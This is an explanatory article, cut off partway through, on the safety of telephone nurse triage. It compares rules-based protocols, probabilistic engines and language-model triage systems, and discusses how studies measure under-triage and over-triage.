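# The safety of AI-assisted telephone nurse triage

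## Telephone nurse triage and the place of software in it

In telephone nurse triage, a nurse assesses a patient's symptoms over the phone, without an examination, and gives the caller a disposition. The disposition is the level of care the caller should seek and how soon, ranging from an immediate ambulance to care at home. National health services, insurers and hospitals run these lines, many of them around the clock, and software that proposes the disposition is now common. The safety of this arrangement depends on how often the software is wrong, how often the nurse is wrong, and how often the nurse catches the software's mistakes.

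In an ordinary call, a father phones at two in the morning about his three-year-old daughter, who has been hot since supper and now has a temperature of 39.2°C. The nurse takes the child's name and age, then a phone number and address in case the line drops or an ambulance is needed. The nurse next asks about signs of an emergency that would cut the call short, such as whether the girl is breathing normally, whether she wakes and looks at him, whether she has had a fit, and whether she has a rash that doesn't fade when he presses a glass against it. The answers are reassuring, so the nurse moves on to dangers that develop more slowly, asking how much the girl has drunk, when she last passed urine, how long the fever has lasted, and what medicine he has given her and how much.

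The nurse is following a triage protocol, a written set of questions for one complaint, ordered from most to least urgent, each leading to a disposition. If the line uses software, the nurse enters the answers and the software displays a recommended disposition. Tonight it is care at home. The nurse agrees and tells the father, so care at home becomes the final disposition, the one the caller gets. A nurse who disagreed could override the recommendation by giving a different disposition.

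The nurse then tells the father to phone back or go to an emergency department if the girl becomes hard to wake, struggles to breathe, stops drinking or develops a rash that does not fade. Telling callers which changes should make them call back or seek urgent care is known as safety-netting. It matters because the nurse chooses a disposition after hearing about a few minutes of an illness that may last for days, and a child who was rightly kept at home at two o'clock may need an ambulance by six. It can also help correct a wrong disposition, provided the caller remembers the advice and acts on it. *Exploring two-step and one-step urgent care telephone triage* (Sexton, Dale and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 25 patients and carers in England and Northern Ireland, one of whom described such a conversation. The nurse had told her to keep watch and to go to the emergency department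 if any other symptoms arose. She stayed at home, partly, she said, because the nurse had calmed her so much.

### What a nurse cannot do by phone

The nurse in this call has only what she hears to go on. She cannot judge the colour of the child's skin, press on the belly, count breaths by watching the chest or take a pulse, and her only measurement came from the father's thermometer. In *Safety in Teletriage by Nurses and Physicians*, Haimi and Wheeler (2024) describe the work as making decisions with incomplete and unreliable information, in encounters that last two to ten minutes, usually with a patient the nurse does not know. Some services now add video or readings from wearable devices.

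Often the nurse cannot rely on the patient's own words either. A toddler cannot say where it hurts, so she works from what a parent has noticed. *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* (Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, 2023) analysed 289,810 calls that nurses handled for four English urgent care providers, and found that around 20% concerned children under four. Relative to their share of the population, children under two generated more than five times as many calls as adults aged 35 to 44, and people aged 85 and over more than four times as many. NHS 111's online service, *Check your symptoms*, further increases the share of calls about young children by directing anyone seeking help for a child under five to phone instead.

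Nurses make up some of the loss by listening. They can ask a parent to hold the phone near the child's mouth, and they can hear whether a breathless adult finishes a sentence. They can also leave silences for the caller to fill. One man interviewed by Sexton and colleagues praised a nurse for doing this, because what he said, relevant or not, could contain the clue. Haimi and Wheeler interviewed 15 doctors on an Israeli children's phone service and one American nurse, who said they relied on experience and intuition alongside structured protocols. This small group was describing its own practice, so the interviews are evidence of how clinicians think they cope but do not measure how well they do.

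### The disposition scale and the two ways to be wrong

Services word their dispositions differently, but most scales run along the same line. The software in the English study by Sexton and colleagues has seven levels:

1. Emergency
2. Immediate care within 1 hour
3. Immediate care within 2 hours
4. Urgent care within 4 to 6 hours
5. Same-day care within 24 hours
6. A routine primary care appointment
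7. Self-care, or no urgency

Triage services tend to tell callers where to seek care as well as how soon. Australia's national line, for instance, may direct people to a family doctor, an urgent care clinic, a pharmacy or an emergency department, according to the Australian Department of Health's *New 1800MEDICARE offers free, 24/7 health advice anywhere in Australia*. Differences between systems complicate research. To compare the dispositions of two English systems, Sexton and colleagues had to match one set of levels to the other by hand, with a clinician's help.

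Under-triage is a disposition less urgent than the patient needed, and over-triage is one more urgent than needed. If the feverish girl has early meningitis and needed level 1, care at home is under-triage by six levels, and an appointment within 24 hours would still have been under-triage by four. If she has a cold and the nurse sends her to an emergency department, that is over-triage. Both definitions depend on what the patient needed, not on how carefully the nurse worked. A nurse can ask every question in the protocol and still under-triage because the father has not looked at the child's back, where the rash is.

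Haimi and Wheeler call under-triage "underreferral" and over-triage "overreferral", and treat overreferral as probably safe but not cost-effective. That is mostly fair for the individual patient, whose family loses a night's sleep, but less so for a whole service, because unnecessary referrals add to the load on emergency departments and may lengthen other patients' waits. A service could eliminate under-triage by sending every caller an ambulance, so a low rate of under-triage means little without the rate of over-triage.

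The final disposition is also only advice. *Service use, clinical outcomes and user experience associated with urgent care services* (Sexton, Dale and colleagues) reviewed 31 studies of phone triage with software. In three of them, 60% to 70% of callers told to go to an emergency department went. In four, 2.4% to 22% of callers given a different disposition went anyway. A correct disposition can therefore fail to protect a patient who ignores it, and an under-triaged patient sometimes goes to the hospital despite the advice.

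### One step or two

Most countries use one-step triage, in which the first person to assess the caller is a nurse or, occasionally, another clinician. Healthdirect in Australia and the Ask Mayo Clinic line in the United States work this way. Northern Ireland does too, with a receptionist usually taking the caller's details before a clinician phones back.

England, Scotland and Wales use two-step triage. In England, people who dial 111, the health service's urgent advice line, first speak to a call handler. The call handler is a trained operator without a clinical qualification who works through questions in a program called NHS Pathways. A clinician, usually a nurse, then triages about half of callers again and may use different software. This is meant to reserve scarce clinical time for the callers who need it, and Sexton and colleagues expect shortages of clinicians to make the model more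 common.

In the records that Sexton and colleagues studied, nurses at the second step lowered the urgency of 74% of calls and raised it for 12%. The researchers did not follow the patients to see who turned out to be ill, so these changes are disagreements and not proven errors. Still, they show that the urgency assigned to a call can depend heavily on whether the caller reaches a nurse, and some callers are unlikely to. Callers the call handler classes as emergencies should go straight to the ambulance service, and those who get self-care advice rarely reach the second step either. For the self-care group, a person without clinical training, working with software, has usually given the final disposition, with no nurse to notice under-triage.

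Callers notice the handover between the two steps. The mother of a three-year-old told Sexton and colleagues that she was frustrated at having to wait for another call and repeat the whole story before anything happened. An older man said of the first step, "There wasn't a lot of human touch. It was just tap, tap, tap." In a more serious case, a nurse referred a woman to the ambulance service, which sent her back to the start of the NHS 111 process. Her problem later put her in hospital. Only seven of the 25 people interviewed had used the one-step service, and all the interviews took place during the pandemic, so the study is better evidence of how two-step triage can go wrong than of which model is better.

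### Where software came in, and its three roles

Clinicians have given informal phone advice since the 1970s, and organised systems began to appear in the mid-1990s. Haimi and Wheeler trace part of the demand to American health maintenance organisations, insurers that also provide care, which saw that they could save money by reserving appointments for the sickest patients. Early protocols were on paper. Computerised versions displayed the questions and recorded the answers. Probabilistic systems came later, and they weigh the answers together to estimate what might be wrong. The most recent systems use language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can conduct the conversation themselves.

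The kind of software matters less for safety than where it sits in the call. AI can occupy three positions.

Software can advise the nurse during the call. This is called decision support, and the nurse makes and answers for the decision. Nurses on Healthdirect's helpline, for example, currently use a triage tool from the company Infermedica. According to Infermedica's *When AI picks up*, the tool's results screen shows the recommended disposition, the nurse's own recommendation and what the patient has decided to do. Healthdirect Australia's *Research shows Healthdirect is transforming how Australians access healthcare* (2026) reports that nurses agree with the tool in 83% of cases. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because the nurse and the software can agree on a wrong answer.

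AI can also interview the caller before a nurse decides. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the North Carolina institute is extending an AI voice agent to the nurse triage line at all eight of its locations, after a pilot in which the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. The agent collects intake information and filters out non-clinical requests, according to *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026). A nurse still decides about the symptoms that reach her, but the agent's filtering affects which ones do. A chemotherapy patient who calls to move an appointment because she feels feverish is making both a scheduling request and an urgent clinical one, and the fall in calls to nurses does not show how the agent sorts such calls. England is testing a written version of this role in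 the NHS App, where a tool questions patients and summarises their symptoms for clinicians, according to *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (HTN, 2026).

In the remaining position, autonomous triage, software gives the patient a disposition with no clinician deciding the case. NHS 111 online already does this. The user answers questions about a symptom, and the website displays what to do next, anywhere from calling an ambulance to staying at home. The outcome can also be a callback from a nurse, in which case the website has in effect done the interview for a human decision. Other users get their disposition from the website with no clinician involved. Autonomous triage does not require a language model, and a plain questionnaire qualifies if no clinician decides the case. Newer plans use a language model. Healthdirect Australia's *An AI health assistant Australians can trust*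 (2026), for example, describes a trial that would put triage inside ChatGPT, with a nurse available on request.

England's call handlers do not fit neatly into any of these positions. Callers speak to a person, so the service does not feel automated. But a handler is not the same safeguard as a nurse, because when a call ends with the handler's advice, no clinician has made any decision.

Australia's Healthdirect helpline has more than 750 nurses. The quarterly counts in Healthdirect Australia's *Quarterly Report July* (2025) and *Quarterly Report January* (2026) add up to about 1.43 million calls in the year to March 2026, or some 3,900 a day. NHS 111 in England receives more than 50,000 calls a day, according to Sexton and colleagues (2023). If one call in a thousand ended in a dangerous under-triage, that would affect about four patients a day on the Australian line and fifty on the English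 one.

In Australia, people now start Healthdirect's online Symptom Checker more often than they call its helpline. Between January and March 2026, they started the checker 404,362 times, while the helpline received 343,952 calls, a figure Healthdirect Australia says it may revise. The checker's completion rate was 67.6%.

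## How software reaches a recommended disposition

Healthdirect's nurses and its online Symptom Checker use the same software to turn a patient's answers into a recommended disposition. The software estimates probabilities, whereas the nurse assessing the feverish three-year-old followed an ordered list of questions. Language models have added two more designs. A service can ask the model directly what the caller should do, or have it work through a protocol question by question. The four designs fail at different points and leave investigators with very different records after a bad outcome.

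### Stopping at the first yes

In a rules-based protocol, clinicians have done most of the medical reasoning in advance, by deciding which questions belong to which disposition. Under the first-positive rule, the nurse works down from the most urgent group of questions and stops at the first "yes". The group containing that question gives the recommended disposition. This order protects the sickest callers, because the nurse finds out whether someone needs an ambulance before asking about milder problems. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User’s Guide* (2026) sets out the rule for an American collection of 268 adult and 265 children's protocols, which by the publisher's count covers over 98% of medical calls. In England's NHS Pathways, questions about life-threatening problems also come early in the call.

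The protocol below, for adults who are vomiting, is fictional and far too short for real use.

| Order | Question | Disposition if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the patient confused or too weak to stand? | Ambulance now |
| 2 | Does the vomit contain blood, other than a few red streaks on one occasion? | Emergency department now |
| 3 | Has the patient had constant belly pain for more than two hours? | Emergency department now |
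| 4 | Has the patient gone twelve hours without passing urine? | Doctor within 4 hours |
| 5 | Has the vomiting lasted more than two days? | Doctor within 24 hours |
| 6 | Is the patient vomiting, with none of the above? | Care at home |

One answer can move a caller's recommended disposition almost from one end of the scale to the other. Two men of 45 phone on the same evening. Each has vomited five times since breakfast, can stand, is thinking clearly and has seen no blood. The nurse asks both about pain. The first man gets cramps just before he vomits, and they go away afterwards, so his answer to question 3 is "no". He also answers "no" to questions 4 and 5, so the protocol recommends care at home. The second man's pain started at noon and has not let up since, so his answer to question 3 is "yes" and the protocol recommends the emergency department. The nurse stops there and doesn't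 ask how long he has been vomiting, because no answer could make his disposition less urgent.

Under the Schmitt-Thompson rules, the nurse may ask the questions within a group in any order and skip those the caller has already answered, but she must know the answer to every question in a group before moving down to the next. In 5% to 10% of calls she needs two protocols, usually because the symptoms come from unrelated parts of the body, and she then gives the caller the more urgent of the two recommendations. Some programs branch instead of following a list. The Mayo Clinic software in *Clinical decision support improves quality of telephone triage documentation* had 140 algorithms, some with several hundred possible questions, and chose each new set of questions based on the answers to the last.

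The rule can only work on the protocol the nurse has opened. Schmitt-Thompson warns that choosing the wrong protocol can cause serious triage errors, and includes redirections to catch some of these mistakes. For example, the children's fever protocol sends the nurse to a different protocol if the child has had a seizure. When a caller has several symptoms, the nurse should choose the protocol for the most serious one, which means making a clinical judgment before the protocol has helped her.

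A subtler weakness is that the protocol considers each answer separately. Suppose the next caller is a woman of 80 with diabetes. She has had constant pain for an hour and a half, last passed urine eleven hours ago and has been vomiting for a day and a half. Each symptom falls just short of the threshold for a "yes", so the fictional protocol recommends care at home. Its writers could add a question for that combination, but they could not foresee them all. Under Schmitt-Thompson, the nurse decides such cases and may choose a more urgent disposition because of a complicated medical history, several moderately urgent symptoms or a long journey to care. If the patient sounds very sick or weak, the nurse should have her seen immediately, even when every answer is "no". A program that only counts the answers has no equivalent of that instruction.

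In ClearTriage, a program for working through such protocols, the nurse ticks the first question answered yes, which documents the reason for the disposition. A reviewer of the second man's call would see a tick beside constant belly pain and could check it against the recording. The tick also implies that the nurse ruled out everything above it, but it does not prove that she asked those questions.

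### Weighing the answers together

*Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* found that the protocol software in Dutch out-of-hours care performed poorly for adults with this symptom, and proposed adding a model that predicts the risk of a life-threatening event. Australia has gone further toward probabilistic triage. Healthdirect's nurses once used a system with about 400 standard guidelines (Tran, Gibson and colleagues, 2017, *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older*). Healthdirect piloted Infermedica's probabilistic engine in one state in 2022 and extended it across the helpline in 2023, according to Healthdirect Australia's *Quality and safety of Healthdirect’s triage service statement*.

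The engine takes in the patient's age and sex and a list of symptoms and risk factors, each marked present, absent or unknown. Its knowledge base covers more than 900 diseases, 1,800 symptoms and 340 risk factors, according to *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026), a study by Infermedica staff. The engine uses age and sex to set a starting probability for each disease. It then adjusts the probabilities after every answer and picks the follow-up question that should be most informative. According to *Diagnosis*, in Infermedica's developer documentation, the signal to stop depends on the number of questions so far and the engine's confidence in its ranking of conditions.

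The arithmetic behind such an update is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The numbers in this example are fictional. Out of 1,000 middle-aged callers with chest pain, suppose 20 are having a heart attack, or 2%. The software asks whether the patient is sweating. Suppose half of the people having a heart attack would say yes, along with a tenth of everyone else. That makes 10 sweating callers with a heart attack and 98 without one. A caller who says yes is one of these 108 people, so the probability of a heart attack becomes

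10 ÷ (10 + 98) = 9.3%.

Among the 892 callers who say no, 10 are having a heart attack, so for them the probability drops to 1.1%. If the service sends an ambulance to anyone above 5% and tells callers between 1% and 5% to see a doctor the same day, this answer decides between the two. (Where to draw those lines depends on how much over-triage the service will accept in order to avoid under-triage.)

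The software's next question for the sweating caller is whether the pain comes on when he presses on his chest. Suppose 10% of heart attack patients would say yes, compared with 40% of the others. Of the 108 sweating callers, 1 with a heart attack and about 39 without would then say yes. If he says yes, his probability of a heart attack falls back to 2.5%, and the recommendation changes from an ambulance to a doctor the same day.

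A protocol that listed sweating under the ambulance level would have stopped before anyone asked about tenderness. A probabilistic engine can take account of reassuring evidence and add up several weak warning signs, like those of the 80-year-old woman. But one mistaken reassuring answer can also cancel a true alarming one. The calculation also assumes that sweating and tenderness occur independently, both among people with a heart attack and among people without. Symptoms often cluster, and a model that ignores this will count the same evidence twice.

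Infermedica's engine considers how severe the most likely conditions are, but also checks for alarming symptoms and for pairs of findings that together call for a higher level of care than either would alone. For example, high blood pressure in the last three months of pregnancy calls for emergency care, according to Infermedica's *Triage*. The engine recommends one of five levels, from an ambulance to self-care. At Healthdirect, a second program then matches that level to the services available, using the caller's location, the time of day and each service's entry rules. A virtual emergency department, for instance, may not take patients of every age. An error in either program can therefore send a caller to the wrong place.

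An engine of this kind cannot take account of a condition missing from its knowledge base. Luckraj, Strazzari and colleagues tested the software on written patient cases before Healthdirect adopted it (*Assessing the Safety of a New Clinical Decision Support System*). They had to leave a bluebottle jellyfish sting, a common hazard on Australian beaches, out of the first round because the European-built engine did not yet cover it. The engine's interview can also lack relevant questions. Symptoms that would otherwise suggest flu can indicate a tropical disease if the patient has recently travelled, but the interview does not include questions about geography, according to Infermedica's documentation for developers, so the service has to add them itself, as Healthdirect does.

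The recommended disposition also depends on what the user enters. In the first round of tests by Luckraj and colleagues, the Healthdirect medical team reviewed 23 results that differed from the expected disposition and judged that in 12 of them the engine had responded appropriately to what the tester had entered. Those 12 mismatches came from how a clinician had translated a written case into the program's terms. A nurse has to do the same kind of translation during a live call.

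Infermedica has also built a chat version in which a language model does this translation and the engine still sets the level. Marecka and colleagues report that 73% of the items the model extracted were correct in an early internal check on 2,500 messages, but they did not validate this figure. The incorrect items would reach the engine as if the patient had reported them. On 120 written cases, however, the chat version performed as well as the questionnaire.

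A disposition based on probabilities is harder to review than one based on a ticked question. The engine returns a code for the main reason behind each level. In a sample from the documentation, it recommends a doctor's appointment within 24 hours for a 30-year-old man with a severe headache and a stiff neck, and returns a code showing that he reported "serious" evidence. A reviewer can tell from the code that an alarming symptom, rather than a probable disease, set the level, but not how close the man came to an emergency disposition. A service can also store the answers and the ranked conditions, but Infermedica limits how many conditions the engine returns, to stop others from reverse-engineering its model.

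### Asking a language model directly

The simplest design to build gives a language model a description of the patient and a list of permitted dispositions, and asks it to choose one. The service can also request a sentence of explanation. The model relies on patterns it learned from a very large body of text, rather than on a question order set by clinicians and written rules for which findings lead to which disposition. Callers can describe their problem in their own words, and nobody has to maintain hundreds of protocols.

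Language models can misjudge urgency when an important fact comes up late in a conversation. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models emergency department conversations between a nurse and a patient, a portion at a time, and asked for an urgency level at five points in each conversation. The models based their judgments largely on the first four turns, where the patient gives the main complaint, and reading the rest did not improve them. Deleting large parts of the later conversation barely changed the scores, but deleting the opening turns did change them, and the scores recovered when the researchers put those turns back at the end.

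When asked to list warning signs from the later turns, two of the models found about twice as many in the most urgent simulated cases as in the least urgent, so they had not simply overlooked the later material. But in the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could read, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on. In a further test on 50 conversations, the models and three clinicians could choose when to commit to a level, and the clinicians tended to wait longer. Every clinician scored at least 0.887 and the best model scored 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct levels and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

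Most of those conversations were synthetic, none took place by phone, and developers have since released newer models. The pattern would still be dangerous on a nurse line, because the second vomiting man opens with the same words as the first and mentions the pain that should send him to hospital only when someone asks.

Irrelevant wording can also change a model's answer. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical cases to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound more emotional or less certain. On cases where the majority view among physicians stayed the same after the rewriting, five models lost between 1.3 and 14.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The researchers tested older models and used a language model to rewrite the cases. The finding is still relevant to nurse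 lines, where calm and frightened callers report the same symptoms and a protocol question about constant pain has the same answer for both.

If the model chose the disposition, a reviewer of a disputed call would have the description, the disposition and perhaps the model's explanation. The explanation may sound sensible without connecting the advice to any standard the service has agreed to follow. Partly for this reason, *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) does not let the model choose the disposition.

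### Making the model follow the protocol

ALLMTS, which a team at the Polish company Vstorm published in October 2026, uses a language model to carry out Schmitt-Thompson's protocols for adults. It works from the short note a nurse writes during a call, so a person has already done the interview. One published test note describes a 59-year-old woman whose left arm had suddenly gone weak half an hour earlier. She dropped a pan and could not move her fingers, but the arm was back to normal within five minutes.

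The program first extracts her age, her sex and her main reason for calling. It compares the note with the titles of 314 protocols and keeps the 50 closest matches, and the language model must select one of them. The model then answers every question in that protocol, yes or no, for all levels of urgency at once. If a question has several parts, ordinary logic combines them, and a stated exception turns the answer to "no". A fixed rule, rather than the model, then finds the most urgent level with a "yes" and returns its disposition, which for this woman should be the emergency department now. The past tense in her note matters because Schmitt-Thompson's office-hours protocol for similar symptoms lists sudden numbness on one side under the ambulance level if it is still present. If the model missed that she had recovered, the program could easily recommend an ambulance.

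Sometimes the first question to get a "yes" points to a more suitable protocol, and the program switches to that protocol and starts again. If no question gets a "yes", the program makes no recommendation.

Janiszewski and colleagues tested the system on 566 synthetic cases with 14 possible dispositions. They compared it with three simpler arrangements that used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A panel of five nurses provided a human comparison on 50 of the cases.

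| Method | Accuracy, 566 cases | Under-triage | Over-triage | Accuracy, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Model reads the selected protocol and chooses | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Model searches the web and chooses | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Model chooses directly | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Five nurses | – | – | – | 0.944 |

Giving the model the right protocol to read raised accuracy from 0.47 to 0.90, which accounted for most of the improvement. Requiring it to answer each question added another five points. Web search made little difference, so the model's errors were not mainly due to a lack of access to general medical information.

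Some of the errors behind the model's low score on its own were disagreements with one publisher's fine distinctions. The correct answer in each case came from Schmitt-Thompson's protocols, and a model that had never seen them could only guess where they draw the line between, say, a doctor within 4 hours and an emergency department now. When the researchers asked it to choose among five broad levels of urgency instead, its accuracy was 0.67. Its errors leaned heavily toward over-triage. Over ten runs on the 50 cases, scored on the broad levels, the model alone got 12 cases wrong every time, so taking a vote across runs would not have corrected them. ALLMTS got 47 cases right every time and none wrong every time.

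The comparison with nurses is nearly a tie, since the difference between 0.98 and 0.944 is less than two cases in 50. It was also made while validating the cases, not in a trial on real calls.

The origin of the cases raises a larger doubt. The people who write the protocols produced them, using a language model for the first drafts, and designed each one to test a single question in a single protocol. Vstorm is a software partner of the company that owns the protocols. A case built this way will nearly always include enough detail to answer that question. The researchers acknowledge the circularity, and also ran ALLMTS on two sets of cases that other teams had written for other purposes. Accuracy fell to 0.41 on 43 cases from one set and 0.58 on 37 from the other. The program found no "yes" answer in over half of the errors on the first set, while most errors on the second were definite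 recommendations at the wrong level. Clinical experts who reviewed these cases thought many had too little detail to triage without asking the patient more questions.

A system that talks to the patient can ask for clarification. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, built a chatbot called TriageMD around 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association handbook. If a reply is vague or off the subject, the chatbot asks again, and it moves to the next question only after a definite "yes" or "no". On 37,200 synthetic replies it responded acceptably 99.1% of the time, counting a request for clarification as acceptable. Even so, if it had an independent 0.9% chance of mishandling each reply, about 9% of ten-question conversations would contain at least one mistake.

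TriageMD was weakest at choosing the flowchart, the step that Schmitt-Thompson warns nurses about. It chose correctly for 84.7% of 2,000 synthetic opening statements. It often made mistakes when a statement included related complaints, such as chest pain and shortness of breath.

This design leaves the most detailed record of the four. ALLMTS stores the protocol it selected, its answer to every question, any switch to another protocol and the question that triggered the switch. If the woman with the weak arm got the wrong advice, a reviewer could find the answer that caused it and compare it with the note. But the answers are based only on the note, so if the nurse never asked about something, or asked and did not write it down, the reviewer would see the same "no" as if the patient had denied it.

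### Symptoms nobody mentioned

ALLMTS treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent. Suppose a nurse doesn't ask the second vomiting man about pain and writes: "Vomited five times since breakfast. No blood. Able to stand. Passing urine." Under the fictional protocol, the program would answer "no" to question 3 and recommend care at home for a man who has been in constant pain since noon.

Counting silence as "no" tends to produce under-triage, because under the first-positive rule only a "yes" can make a disposition more urgent. The main exception is when the missing detail would have made an alarming symptom less urgent, such as bleeding that amounted to a few streaks, and the error is then over-triage. The results on the outside cases fit this pattern. Under-triage was 0.34 in one set and 0.29 in the other, compared with 0.25 and 0.13 for over-triage, although the researchers counted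 cases with no recommendation as under-triage.

When a carefully written test case doesn't mention a symptom, the omission is usually harmless, because the author has included whatever matters. On a phone call, the caller may have forgotten the symptom or thought it irrelevant, or the nurse, who cannot see him holding his stomach, may never have asked. An older Dutch study, *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, found that phone triagists asked so few of the obligatory questions that even correct self-care advice was, in nearly all calls, an educated guess. Software reading notes from calls like those would find many symptoms unmentioned and could take that as reassuring.

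In the chest pain example, denying sweating lowers a caller's probability of a heart attack from 2% to 1.1%, but if nobody asks him about sweating, it should stay at 2%. If the software treated five unasked questions as denials, each as informative as the one about sweating and independent of the rest, it would cut his probability from 2% to about 0.1% with no new information about him. This is why Infermedica instructs developers never to use "absent" and "unknown" interchangeably. Schmitt-Thompson's rule that the nurse must know every answer in a group before moving down protects against the same error, as long as she follows it.

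A language model may not detect a missing fact on its own. *PSEBench* (2026) tested models on reports of patient-safety incidents, which differ from triage notes, and removed a needed fact from 1,362 of the reports. The leading commercial models usually asked one question. Several others often asked none, and the models that specialised in medicine almost never asked any. One small model asked four or more questions in most cases but recovered few of the missing facts. A service therefore cannot assume that a model will ask about missing information, or that its questions will be the right ones.

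Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version of ALLMTS with a separate "unknown" answer, which would prompt a question to the caller or pass the case to a nurse. *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* describes a prototype that recommends questions to the person taking the call.

Callers will not always know the answer to a question. A daughter phoning about her father from another city, for example, may not know whether he is confused. Liu and colleagues suggest giving each question in a flowchart a third path for such replies, which could lead to a different question, join the "yes" or "no" path, or refer the patient to a clinician. Joining the "no" path would be hard to defend if a "yes" would mean sending an ambulance. Often, though, the caller can find out while the nurse waits, as the father of the feverish girl can by checking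 her back for a rash.

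## Measuring disposition errors, and how often people make them

Care at home was the right disposition for the feverish three-year-old only if she was not seriously ill, and nobody on the call could be sure of that. Researchers counting a nurse line's errors have the same problem, so they adopt a reference standard, which is what the study treats as the right disposition. It may be the opinion of experts who listen to the recording, an answer fixed in advance for an actor with a scripted illness, or the care the patient later received. The choice of standard can greatly affect the reported error rate. Two studies of the same Danish phone line, two years apart, reported under-triage rates that differ about a hundredfold.

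### What counts as the right disposition

Expert reviewers can judge dispositions from call recordings, which let them hear what the nurse heard. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (2020), Graversen, Christensen and colleagues gave a panel of 24 doctors recordings of 1,294 calls to two Danish out-of-hours services. Family doctors, nurses with decision support or doctors of other specialties had handled the calls, and beeps masked anything that would reveal which group had handled each one. The panel rated each disposition on a seven-point scale from severe under-triage to severe over-triage.

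However, experts often disagree with each other and with their own earlier ratings. In *Development and testing of the KERNset*, Smits, Keizer and colleagues (2017) asked experienced raters to mark 114 Dutch calls on a five-point scale. Two outside raters gave the same mark for only 38% of calls on whether the call-taker had judged the urgency appropriately. When raters re-marked some of the calls four weeks later, they repeated their own marks 55% of the time across all items. The Danish team reduced this problem by merging the seven points of its scale into broader groups, on which doctors had agreed acceptably in an earlier test, but only one doctor assessed each call. The doctors also rated call-takers who shared their professional background slightly more favourably. The panel included no nurses, so nurses' calls did not get this advantage.

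Reviewers can fault a nurse for not asking a question, but they cannot know what the answer would have been. If she never asked a father to check his daughter's back, for example, they won't learn that the girl had a rash there. Hindsight can also distort their judgment. Huibers, Smits and colleagues (2011) point out in *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* that a call that sounded highly urgent at the time often looks less urgent afterwards.

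Simulated calls can be used to measure disposition errors because the correct disposition for each case is decided in advance. For *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, trained actors phoned each of 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres three times with each of seven cases, making 357 calls. Six of the cases formed pairs that differed in a single answer. In one pair, a five-year-old boy had vomited three times and had a slight headache. In the milder version he had not injured his head, and a panel of family doctors agreed that he could stay at home. In the other he had hit his head that afternoon and needed to be seen the same evening, but the parent remembered the fall only if asked about it. No centre noticed that any caller was an actor.

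The weakness of this method is that the script withholds the decisive fact, the fall. Some real parents would mention it in their first sentence, and others would sound worried enough to prompt more questions. Researchers also choose cases that test the staff, so the error rate applies to difficult calls rather than to the calls that come in on an ordinary evening.

Hospital records are the cheapest standard for judging large numbers of calls. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, linked 98,946 English calls to records of the patients' emergency department visits and hospital admissions over the next 24 hours. But such records reflect what happened after the call as well as the patient's condition during it. Suppose the nurse rightly keeps the feverish girl at home at two o'clock. The girl gets worse, her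 father follows the safety-netting advice, and a hospital admits her at six. The call would count as under-triage, although the nurse and the father both did the right thing. A man who has a small heart attack, stays at home as advised and survives would never appear in the records, so his call would count as correct.

### When the advice fills the emergency department

Hospital records are also flawed because the advice being tested influences who goes to hospital. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls to later emergency department visits. About 11% of callers told to look after themselves or see a primary care service went to an emergency department. Among callers whom NHS 111 sent to an emergency department or referred to the ambulance service, the figure was just under 70%, as Sexton and colleagues report from the same research.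 The gap exists partly because the second group was sicker and partly because people follow the advice they are given.

A hypothetical service that tosses a coin for each of 1,000 callers shows how much the second effect could matter. It tells 500 of them to go to an emergency department and 500 to stay at home. If 70% of the first group and 11% of the second group go, 405 people arrive, 350 of whom were told to go. A researcher who treated attendance as proof of need would conclude that the service had identified 86% of the patients who needed an emergency department, even though its advice was random.

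Admission is a better standard because a hospital doctor decides who needs a bed, but only patients who get to the hospital can be admitted. If doctors admitted the same share of attenders from both groups, the coin toss would still appear to have correctly identified 86% of the patients who needed admission. The bias is probably smaller in practice, because seriously ill people who stay at home at first tend to end up in hospital.

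Callers who ignore the advice leave another gap in the data. *Regional Virtual Acute Care Helpline in Singapore* reports that the helpline referred 397 callers to an emergency department. Hospitals admitted 148 of them and discharged 157 from the emergency department. The researchers counted those 157 as over-triage, a rate of 39.6%. The other 92 did not attend within 72 hours, and nobody knows whether they needed to. The rate would be 51% if it included only the callers who attended.

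Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, measured outcomes that triage advice is unlikely to cause. They followed 40,261 adults who had called NHS 111 in Yorkshire and the surrounding area during the first wave of the pandemic, and looked for deaths and for treatment to support failing lungs, hearts or kidneys within 30 days. Using these outcomes largely prevents triage from appearing accurate just because its advice caused the outcome, but it introduces a different error, because an ambulance that arrives early enough to keep a patient out of intensive care is counted as unnecessary. Thirty days is also a long period over which to judge a phone call, and 44% of the bad outcomes came after the first week.

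### Two rounds of triage on the same calls

The English data are unusual because two people triaged every caller, first a call handler using NHS Pathways and then a clinician using a different program, Odyssey. The calls went to three urgent care providers in north-west England between April 2019 and October 2020. Within 24 hours of the second triage, 21% of the patients had attended an emergency department or been inpatients, including 7,931 who were admitted to hospital.

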